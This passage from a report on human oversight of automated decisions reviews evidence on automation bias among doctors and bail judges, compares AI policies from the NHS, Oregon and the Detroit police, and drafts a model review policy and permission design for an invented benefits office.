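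Training does not reliably prevent the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI worked through six cases with a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's answers to three cases for one randomly chosen group, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so the course may have helped somewhat.

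Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. If using AI eroded the doctors' skill, a rule that relies on their judgement would slowly become less effective.

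#### Doctors and language models

Results from trials with language models are less discouraging but also less certain. Cusacovich and colleagues had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients in April and May 2025. Doctors could see a wrong suggestion in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%).

The comparison group casts doubt on automation bias as the sole explanation. In that group, the system also produced suggestions, but the doctors could not see them. The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and in 19 of these (40%) the doctor independently gave a matching diagnosis. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Doctors seem to make many of the same mistakes as the model, and in such cases a reviewer with no bias towards the machine would still confirm its error.

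Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients each. The physicians answered once on their own, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. Junior doctors and those from outside hematology improved significantly, while blood specialists did not. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse, and the reasoning didn't help. The study counts unchanged answers together with worse ones, so part of this result reflects only that the list couldn't supply the right answer.

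The cardiology trial is the most encouraging. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real cases from patient records. Two of them assessed each case, one with AMIE's help and one without, and specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted rated the results. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

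O'Sullivan and colleagues also conclude that the cardiologists usually caught AMIE's hallucinations. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of cases, and when they challenged AMIE about a heart abnormality that no scan report mentioned, it withdrew the claim. This evidence is weaker than the error rates because it counts only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it can't show what share they missed.

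#### Judges who override

The largest body of real decisions comes from bail hearings, where American judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges did no better than if they had rejected recommendations at random. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

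The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer what they call suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have and overreacted less to highly salient events. In the notation above, they used more U and added less ε. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so these figures depend on statistical methods to estimate it. Still, the study measures real judges' decisions about real defendants, and its results support neither trusting overrides in general nor banning them.

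### Acting on a doubt

A reviewer who suspects an error must also be willing to say so. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it, but one who released him against that advice has to answer for the decision alone.

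Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The judges were presumably more worried about making a visible mistake, since they were unlikely to have learned anything new about defendants in general.

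Fear of blame doesn't always lead people to follow the machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high rates of judicial override and conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. For the benefits office, the effect of blame probably depends on which mistakes its managers complain about. If they question every grant that overturns a refusal and never question a confirmed refusal, reviewers will learn to confirm refusals.

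### Person, system or both

A study that shows people do better with AI than without it may not show whether they do better than the AI alone. The table separates these two comparisons.

| Study and measure | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues' trial with GPT-4: median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues: right diagnosis among up to three | 62% | No significant difference from doctors in either group | 75% |
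| O’Sullivan and colleagues: assessments with significant errors | 24.3% | Not tested | 13.1% |
| Swedish screening trial: cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | Not tested | 6.4 |
| British readers: detection of cancers that the system missed | 71% | 0%, by selection | 39% |

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the software can compare the first and last columns of figures. The Swedish trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, is strong evidence for giving doctors the software in breast screening. But an organisation that already has the software and is deciding whether to require a reviewer needs to compare the system alone with the system and reviewer together. Most of these trials do not include that comparison.

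In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases with or without the model. Access to it barely changed their scores, although the model scored far higher by itself. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test why. Its six cases were also tidy written summaries, which are easier for a language model to handle than a frightened patient. In a 2025 trial that O'Sullivan and colleagues summarise, physicians planning treatment for five written cases scored 6.5% higher with access to GPT-4.

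Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

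*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the meta-analysis with AI agents that find studies, extract the results and update the estimate with little human involvement. Its current estimate is −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with that of Vaccaro and colleagues (−0.39 to −0.07), so the lower estimate doesn't establish that human–AI combinations are getting worse.

Almost all this evidence concerns old systems. The bail data begin in 2016, the radiologists had no real system, and the doctors used GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have replaced. It would be wrong to apply the error rates to current products. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found seems more likely to last, and it suggests that human review will improve accuracy in fewer kinds of decision as systems improve. The benefit should last longest where the reviewer has information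 that the system lacks, as in Allegheny County.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green concluded from the research available in 2022 that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make their algorithms safe. The 41 policies in his survey take three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, including all ten documents about American court scores and the Allegheny tool. Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

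He thinks the first flaw in all three is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. An official can comply with a ban on solely automated decisions just by clicking to approve the output. Officials with discretion can correct errors, but they tend to use that discretion badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

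Green doubts that people can meet the greater demands of the "meaningful" policies. He cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its mistakes. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

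He traces the difficulty to a mismatch that automation researchers have known about since the 1980s. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

The second flaw is that a policy requiring oversight makes a poor system look safe if the oversight doesn't work. Green's example is the Wisconsin judgment that allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so.

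The policies also let agencies promote an algorithm's strengths, then play down its role when challenged. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" that a person would review. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not answer some objections, such as the objection that police facial recognition expands surveillance, however accurate its matches are.

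#### Institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main check to before an agency starts using an algorithm, though he does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and let the software decide. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. His proposal would forbid some uses. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

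| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide without it |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mainly | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with laypeople, because those experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency could adopt the combination only if the experiments showed that decisions improved and that the officials could do the oversight expected of them, and it would have to keep monitoring afterwards.

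In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments that want surveillance technology have needed the council's approval after a discussion at a public meeting. American federal agencies could use their existing process for inviting and answering public comments on new regulations.

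#### How far the argument reaches

Later evidence mostly supports Green's account of the first flaw. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied overrode the algorithm as badly as he would have predicted, and physicians trained in using AI still reasoned less accurately when the model's answers contained planted errors. But his statement that people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions is too broad, given the results from Allegheny County and the one judge in ten who beat the algorithm. Both suggest that review can work when the reviewer has separate information and uses it. An agency could try to create those conditions by giving reviewers the full record and finding out which of them override well.

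Defenders of the policies can also question Green's standard of comparison, which is whether people improve on the algorithm. At many agencies, officials used to decide without software. For these agencies, combining the two is progress if it produces better decisions than the official alone, even if the software alone would score higher in a test. The Swedish and cardiology trials both fit this description. This defence weakens once an agency treats the reviewer as protection against a bad algorithm, because the agency then needs evidence that the reviewer improves on that algorithm.

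A more practical objection is that the proposal would be hard for a small organisation to carry out. A council with four benefits officers can't run two rounds of experiments. An elected body may also approve a bad system because it is cheap. But the council could still run a simple test of whether its reviewers improve decisions. It could give them 200 closed files whose correct results it knows, 20 of them with wrong recommendations, and count how many wrong and how many right recommendations they overturn. If they overturn ten of the 20 wrong ones and nine of the 180 right ones, as in the calculation above, the council should hesitate to describe them as a safeguard.

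Green's scheme is compatible with a rule that a person must decide serious cases. If agencies dropped that rule for systems already in use while waiting for better institutions, nobody would open the woman's letter. His argument counts against using the rule to justify approving a system that the agency would not otherwise trust.

### The claim to a human decision

None of these experiments can settle whether people are owed a human decision regardless of its accuracy. Green accepts Reuben Binns's 2020 argument that individual justice sometimes requires human decisions. He also cites Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) for the view that a general right to them may be inadvisable.

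Binns's side of the argument is clearest in a case that doesn't involve prediction. Suppose a benefits office withholds a month's payment from a man who reported a change of income three weeks late. The rules excuse lateness for "good cause", and he was late because he was sitting with his dying mother. Software could estimate how often past officials accepted such excuses, but he wants somebody to consider whether his reason is good enough. No later event will reveal the correct answer in the way that a tax return reveals an income. An accuracy rate would therefore mean little here, except as a measure of agreement with other officials.

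A general right would extend far beyond cases like his, and there is a serious argument against it. Most refusals in the office depend on whether an income exceeds a limit, and having a person repeat the subtraction gives a claimant little individual consideration. If the reviewer makes more mistakes than the software, the right costs some claimants money they were entitled to. They might reasonably prefer a right to an accurate decision and a quick correction when it is wrong. Officials' individual judgement can also be uneven, as it was with the judges who were harsher on Black defendants with the same scores.

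These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Someone can reject a right to a human decision in every case and still require a person wherever the decision depends on a term such as "good cause", "reasonable" or "best interests of the child". Green's table divides decisions the same way, since it assigns those that need much discretion to people even when the algorithm is trustworthy. Mixed cases are harder. Deciding whether the dismissal letter proves that the woman's job has ended takes some judgement about evidence, even though the refusal looks like arithmetic. In such cases, the office has to rely on both grounds for review.

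The other part of this argument is that someone should be answerable for the decision. The man can ask a reviewer why his mother's illness was not good cause, and she can give a reason that he or an appeals officer can dispute. She could not honestly give one if her only reason were the score. Sánchez cites similar advice from Daniel Sokol, a writer on medical ethics, that clinicians should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that a system produced it.

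But naming a person as responsible can also make it easier for others to shift blame onto them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. So did the police chief, who had himself said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use the software. By the same reasoning, the benefits reviewer should answer for how she read the claimant's explanation, and the managers who bought the scoring system and set its threshold should answer for the 200 refusals it recommends each day.

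## Writing the policy

Underwood and Beech's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) tells staff at the Doncaster and Bassetlaw hospitals in northern England that they "cannot rely solely on the use of AI for decision making" and that there must be "substantial involvement from an appropriately qualified human". RDaSH, a neighbouring NHS trust, uses the same wording in its *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy*.

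A nurse following this would need to know which decisions it covers, what makes a case doubtful, who counts as qualified and what that person may change. She would also need to know what to consult besides the output, what to write down, which exceptions exist and who may grant them. Somebody also has to decide when to revise the policy. RDaSH tells clinicians to record their decisions and reasons in the patient's notes, but it doesn't define "substantial" or "appropriately qualified". Nothing in its policy would settle a disagreement between the nurse and her manager about whether ten seconds of reading was enough.

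### Which cases the policy covers

Oregon's state government adopted a fuller set of documents on 16 June 2026. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers generative AI, which produces new text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions with little human intervention. It excludes systems that use only data analytics, statistical modelling or machine learning. If the invented benefits office were in Oregon, the policy probably wouldn't cover its scoring software. It would cover a language model that replaced the score by reading the file and writing a recommendation, even though the applicant would have just as much to lose in both cases.

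For the systems it covers, the State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists higher-risk uses, such as evaluating someone's eligibility for a service, and requires the state's chief information officer to approve each one. An auditor can check for that approval, but the framework also forbids decision-making "without appropriate human review", which an auditor can't check without knowing what counts as appropriate. The framework is firmer about not letting AI make final decisions on benefits or eligibility without human approval, but only in a list of "potential mitigations" from which agencies may choose.

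Detroit's police have a clause on scope that leaves less room for dispute. Robert Williams sued the city in 2021 over his arrest after a wrong facial recognition result. His is one of at least six such American lawsuits listed by the ACLU of Maryland. His settlement, an exhibit to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes a police directive on the technology. Officers may request a search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, so a clerk can check the crime on the request form against that list.

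Triggers for edge cases tend to be vaguer. Mayne (2025), in *Approval & Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, asks data scientists at Somerset NHS Foundation Trust to "remain vigilant for potential edge cases" and to seek advice when uncertain. It would be hard to show that anyone had broken this clause. In Detroit, examiners must reject a photograph whose quality is "unsuitable". If they find a match, they must list whatever makes it less reliable, such as low light or a partly covered face, so the investigator knows about the doubt. Two examiners may still disagree about what is unsuitable. By contrast, software can test a fixed trigger, such as the benefits office's €200 limit on the gap between declared and reported income.

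### Who decides, and on what evidence

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires agencies to specify what a person must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. This is better than requiring "an appropriately qualified human", because the agency has to identify the people. Earlier Oregon guidance asked for a reviewer whose seniority matched the importance of the content, but a senior manager may lack relevant experience, such as having assessed benefit claims.

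Oregon describes the review in less detail. In its example of a low-risk use, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Before releasing it, she should be able to say honestly that she takes responsibility for it, including any errors. In the case of the woman who lost one of her two jobs, a benefits reviewer could do all this and approve the refusal without opening the letter of dismissal.

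Oregon wrote that example for internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights, and so far it has explained review most fully for these lower-risk uses. For higher-risk uses, it requires agencies to identify the risks and the human review in more detail, but the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) describes the specifications as "still in development". The state's draft *Copilot General Usage Policy and Procedure*, which covers Microsoft's AI assistant, advises employees to ask their manager how much review is appropriate.

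Detroit police tightened their facial recognition policy several times, and the changes show how adding reviewers differs from adding evidence. In 2019 the department warned officers in capital letters that a match was not a positive identification. The Detroit Police Department (2020) also required a second examiner and a supervisor to corroborate and sign each lead. An August 2023 amendment to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) also required written approval from two commanding officers before any arrest or warrant request.

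None of these steps guarantees new information, because everyone who signs may be looking at the same match and a line-up based on it.

The directive in the 2024 settlement bars officers from arresting anyone or requesting a warrant on a match and a line-up identification alone. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence". A separate directive on line-ups requires a supervisor to make sure that reliable evidence independently points to the suspect before a witness sees his photograph. The Detroit Police Department (2024) tells investigators to specify the corroborating evidence on a form with boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, witness statements and other evidence. Both commanding officers mark the form "approved" or "denied" and sign it.

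The clause on evidence is still open to dispute because it gives examples of acceptable evidence, including phone data, DNA and eyewitness testimony, but no test for whether evidence is independent. The form also has three blank lines for "other" evidence, so the commanders have to judge whether something like a neighbour's vague recollection is enough.

The police now hardly use the software. Lengel (2026), in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*, reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. BridgeDetroit reports that only one of the nine produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches in breach of the policy from 1 to 25 January. One lead in a year is too few to show whether the evidence clause prevents wrongful arrests. A demanding policy may lead an organisation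 to use a system much less, but these figures don't establish why the police cut back.

### Records, exceptions and revision

Organisations also differ in how precisely they word the remaining clauses. The Arkansas Office of State Technology (2026), for example, words its revision clause differently from the *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and approval Policy* (2026) of the North East and North Cumbria Integrated Care Board, an NHS planning body.

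| Element | Hard to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer records | State of Oregon: a review log "if deemed appropriate" | Detroit police: a form that identifies the evidence, with two commanders' signatures |
| Which exceptions exist | Mayne: using AI to decide who may have access to an NHS service is "highly discouraged without ethical approval" | Mayne: AI may replace a clinician's expertise only if it meets a list of conditions |
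| Who may grant them | State of Oregon: for repetitive processes, checking a sample "may constitute sufficient human review", with nobody named to decide when | Mayne: the trust's AI ethics committee must approve any AI that replaces a clinician's expertise |
| When the policy is revised | Arkansas Office of State Technology: "subject to periodic review" | North East and North Cumbria Integrated Care Board: at least once every three years |

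Oregon says that an existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is often enough to show human review. If an agency does keep a log, it lists the reviewer and the content but need not include the reviewer's reasons. The UK regulator, the ICO, asks for more in *Human review*. It expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it, as well as what reviewers considered when making their final decisions. Recording what they considered matters because most decisions agree with the output. If the benefits reviewers overrode ten refusals in a day and recorded only those, nobody could later find out what they had read before confirming the other 190.

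A policy should also state how long the organisation keeps its records. Detroit's police must keep the audit trail of searches for at least a year. Williams's lawsuit lasted from April 2021 to June 2024, so if the police deleted a log after the minimum period, a court could still need it long afterwards.

Somerset sets unusually concrete conditions for replacing a clinician's expertise with AI. They include the ethics committee's approval, certification in the highest risk class for medical devices, a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for misdiagnoses, and a plan for returning to the old way of working if the system fails. Unless these conditions are met, clinical staff may use AI only as decision support. In one of Mayne's examples, the trust holds an employee liable for missing a condition after accepting an AI diagnosis without review.

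The trust's monitoring is less strict. Its staff audit once a year whether each clinical AI system has either a notice saying that it is for decision support or a valid certificate. A system could pass this audit even if nobody had reviewed any of its diagnoses that year.

A fixed revision date is easy to check but can come too late, because a vendor could replace the model behind a system several times in three years. Somerset requires a yearly review, and an earlier one after events such as new technology, changes in legal guidance or concerns from staff. In Detroit, a civilian board must approve every change to the directive. The settlement also forbids the police to weaken its new protections for four years, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce that until June 2028. This protects the policy from a chief who finds it inconvenient, but an ordinary employer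 is unlikely to accept a similar restriction voluntarily.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle the answer in advance, from standards, which leave it to the person applying them. For example, "A reviewer decides every refusal" is a rule, while "A person decides whenever the consequences may be serious" is a standard.

Rules take much less work to audit than standards. In 20 working days, the benefits office's software recommends about 4,000 refusals, and a database query can find any that went out without a reviewer's decision. To audit the standard, somebody would also have to read the 16,000 recommended grants and judge how serious each one was. At ten minutes a file, that would take more than 2,600 hours. If the auditor disagreed with a clerk's judgement, that would be hard to treat as a breach.

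But a rule misses cases its drafters didn't foresee. The office might later let its software close a claim when an applicant hasn't answered a letter within 14 days. A closed claim isn't a refusal, so the rule wouldn't apply, but the standard would still cover an applicant who was in hospital and now has no income.

Gaps like this do more damage once software handles the cases. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how front-line staff normally follow management's rules and use discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. A clerk who knew about the hospital stay might have left the claim open. Software doing the clerk's work has no such discretion and closes the claim on the fifteenth day.

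Caetano and colleagues also point out that standards have a weakness, because organisations with discretion in assessing risk have an incentive to underestimate it. This problem became clear to them in discussions with people who work in risk and compliance. By the same reasoning, a manager with a long queue will be tempted to classify fewer consequences as "serious".

The office can combine the two by treating its list as a minimum. Staff may use their judgement to add a case to the reviewers' queue but not to remove one. If they add thirty closed claims in three months, for example, the office should put closures on the list. The office also needs a way to take decisions off the list, or the queue will keep growing. It should remove them only at scheduled revisions and on evidence, because a manager who can shorten the list on a busy afternoon faces the same temptation as before.

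A single list may not suit every system in an organisation. *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand's AI Forum, recommends setting requirements for each system separately, even when two are technically similar, because their uses and effects can differ. An organisation could put the standard in its general policy and each system's list in its own short annex.

### Every outcome or only adverse ones

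A policy can require human judgement for every outcome or only for those that harm the person concerned. For example, FedScoop reported that a US Department of Homeland Security directive forbids staff from denying benefits based solely on AI outputs. The reported ban doesn't cover granting benefits.

At Canada's immigration department (IRCC), only an officer can refuse a visitor visa application, and the software that sorts applications never refuses one or recommends refusal (IRCC, 2022). The software approves the eligibility part of routine applications (IRCC, *Uses of technology across the department*). An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

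This design has an advantage over the benefits office's because the officer considering a refusal sees no recommendation to refuse that she might simply follow. If the benefits office copied it, reviewers would receive the 200 files without a score or a recommendation. The woman's reviewer would have to work out her income from scratch, and the old wage in the tax record would be one figure to reconcile with the others.

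It doesn't remove the software's influence, though. An officer who knows that the software approves the easy applications may already see the remaining ones as doubtful. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes automated triage shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, and immigration lawyers' experience supports this. IRCC recognises a related danger with a separate tool that looks for signs of fraud. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes a two-step human process meant to stop officers from refusing an application simply because a system flagged it.

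The case for reviewing only adverse outcomes is that the benefits office does far more harm by wrongly refusing a claim than by wrongly granting one, and that reviewers would have much less time for refusals if they also had to check every grant.

One reason to review every outcome is that a wrong grant can also hurt the recipient, because the office recovers the overpayment from her. If the software overpays her by €150 a month for eight months, she owes €1,200 for a mistake she may not have noticed. The office also wouldn't have to decide whether an award smaller than the applicant expected counts as adverse. And reviewers would keep seeing ordinary valid claims, which may help them recognise a valid claim that the software recommends refusing.

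In some fields, a wrong favourable outcome is more dangerous than a wrong adverse one. If software wrongly finds no sign of sepsis, the result is reassuring but the patient goes untreated. If it recommends against investigating a report of child abuse, the parents benefit but the child may suffer. When places are limited, as in social housing, accepting one applicant means turning another away. An adverse-only policy makes most sense when a decision affects one person and the organisation can cheaply correct a mistake in that person's favour. If either error could do serious and lasting harm, a person should judge both outcomes. The benefits office falls between these cases, so it has reason to have staff review doubtful grants and a random sample of other grants, as well as refusals.

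### A model policy for the benefits office

The example policy below is for the invented benefits office. Its figures fit that office's workload and costs, so another office would need its own figures. Some of the wording still calls for judgement. For example, an auditor can count the reasons that reviewers enter, but has to read them to tell whether they make sense.

*Illustration: human judgement in benefit decisions*

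1. Decisions covered. A reviewer decides every case in which the office would refuse, reduce, suspend, close or reclaim a benefit. The software may not put any of these decisions into effect.

2. Edge cases. A reviewer also decides any recommended grant if:
   - its score is below 77;
   - a required field is empty;
   - the applicant's and the employer's figures for her income differ by more than €200 a month;
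   - the software finds that the application is unlike the past cases it learned from; or
   - the applicant reports a recent change that official records may not show.

Any employee may send another case to a reviewer with a one-sentence explanation, but nobody may remove a case from the queue until a reviewer has decided it.

3. Reviewers. The head of benefits appoints reviewers by name. Each must have decided at least 100 claims without the software, and none receives more than 30 files a day. Reviewers may depart from any recommendation without asking permission, with one exception: a second reviewer must agree before the office refuses a claim that the software recommended granting. Managers may not set targets for agreement with the software.

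4. Evidence. Before making a decision under clause 1, the reviewer reads the application and every attachment. The score does not count as evidence. If the case against the applicant rests on a record more than 30 days old, the reviewer asks the applicant or the source of the record whether it is still correct.

5. Records. For every case, whether or not she agrees with the software, the reviewer enters her decision, her reason, and a document or conversation that could have led her to a different result. The software stores the score, the recommendation, the reviewer's name, and the times at which she opened and decided the case. The office keeps these records for six years.

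6. Exceptions. There are none to clause 1. A case that nobody has reviewed stays open, and the office does not refuse it by default. If reviewers cannot keep up, the office may pay grants covered by clause 2 without review for up to five working days.

7. Who may grant an exception. Only the head of benefits may do so, in a signed order that gives the reason. Within a month, she reports to the office's board how many grants the order covered. Only the board may extend it.

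8. Revision. Reviewers check 20 randomly chosen automatic grants each working day. The board reviews this policy every 12 months. It also does so within 30 days if the vendor changes the model, the office moves the threshold, the relevant law changes, or reviewers find more than 20 wrong grants among the last 400 they sampled.

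## Building the rule into the system

Under clause 1 of the example policy, the benefits office's software may not put a refusal into effect. But if the program that calculates the scores also has permission to send letters, one wrong setting could send 200 people a refusal that nobody has read. The office therefore has to build the clause into the software that sends letters and changes payments.

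### The policy as a program

The pseudocode below, a program's steps written in near-English, follows one case through the invented office. It uses the triggers from the example policy.

```
ADVERSE = refuse, reduce, suspend, close, reclaim

when a case arrives:
    output = score(case)                  # save it, but do not show it yet
    case.needs_review =
        output.action is in ADVERSE       # high-risk decision
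        or output.score < 77              # edge-case checks
        or a required field is empty
        or income figures differ by more than 200 euros
        or the case is unlike past cases
        or the applicant reports a recent change
        or an employee has flagged the case

    if not case.needs_review:
        release(case, grant)
        stop

    reviewer = a named reviewer trained for this kind of case,
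               with fewer than 30 files today
    if there is none: keep the case open

    show the application, the attachments and the date of each record
    first = reviewer enters a decision, a reason and the evidence
    show the output
    final = reviewer keeps or changes the decision and gives a reason
    if final is refuse and output.action is grant:
        wait until a second reviewer agrees
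    approval = reviewer signs final for this version of the file
    release(case, final, approval)

release(case, action, approval = none):
    if action is in ADVERSE or case.needs_review:
        block unless approval matches the case, version and action
    send the letter and change the payment
```

The woman who lost one of her two jobs scores 46, so her file goes to a reviewer. The reviewer sees the form, the date of the tax record and the letter of dismissal, but not the score. The reviewer enters "grant" and cites the letter as evidence. The screen then shows her the recommendation to refuse. She keeps her decision and signs it, and the payment goes out.

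The `release` step is a hard stop that blocks an action until a reviewer has approved that action for the current version of the file. A warning would be weaker because a busy reviewer can dismiss it. If a letter from the employer arrives an hour after the reviewer signs a refusal, her approval no longer matches the current version, and the file returns to her.

A hard stop can cause harm, as one did in a hospital trial by delaying treatment. In the benefits office, a hard stop keeps payments running when the software recommends suspending a benefit, but a new applicant gets nothing while a refusal is on hold.

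### Leaving no other route

The check belongs in `release`, and no other program should have permission to send letters or change payments. If the check were only in the reviewer's screen, for example as a "send" button that stays disabled until she enters a reason, it would stop only people who use the screen. An overnight job that sends letters in batches would bypass it, and so would an administrator who edited the database.

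The office also has to decide what each account can do. A possible division is:

| Account | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring software | Read files, save outputs, request a grant that no check has flagged | Request an adverse decision, mark a case as reviewed |
| Reviewer | Decide and sign the cases the software assigns to her | Pick her own cases, sign for a colleague, alter the output |
| Supervisor | Stop the scoring software, move a case to another qualified reviewer | Sign a decision, remove a case from the queue |
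| Administrator or vendor | Install a new model that the head of benefits has approved | Create an approval, send a letter, change a payment |

These accounts serve different purposes because oversight happens at several levels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for trends across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. It adds a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. A supervisor who sees recommended refusals jump to 350 needs the power to stop the software, but not the power to approve a refusal she hasn't read.

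Before launch, the office can test the permissions by using each account to try to send an unapproved refusal. Every attempt should fail. The office should also test less obvious routes, such as a timer that closes a claim after 14 days or a correction tool left over from the old system.

Some outputs take effect without any letter or payment. In the recruitment process that Punzi and colleagues describe, human resources staff make the final decision from the software's shortlist. An employer could put a hard stop on every job offer and still let the ranking alone eliminate everyone below the shortlist. To prevent that, it would need a human approval step before the software drops anyone.

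Permissions give the reviewer control over the result, but Gaube and colleagues point out that she must also understand enough to recognise when to intervene. The design of the screen affects whether she has that understanding.

### Judging before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of applying it to AI advice with 199 online workers.

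Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise.

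| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't significantly improve accuracy across all questions combined. The averages imply that it reduced accuracy on questions the AI got right, from roughly 72% to 67%. If that drop is real, forcing at these rates produces more correct answers only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

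In the earlier example, 20 of the benefits office's 200 recommended refusals were wrong. Forcing could therefore increase the total number of errors there and still reduce the harm, because a wrong refusal is much more harmful than a wrong grant.

Users rated the forcing designs significantly more complex than the simpler ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, though chance could explain both differences. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An office that picks the design its reviewers prefer could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

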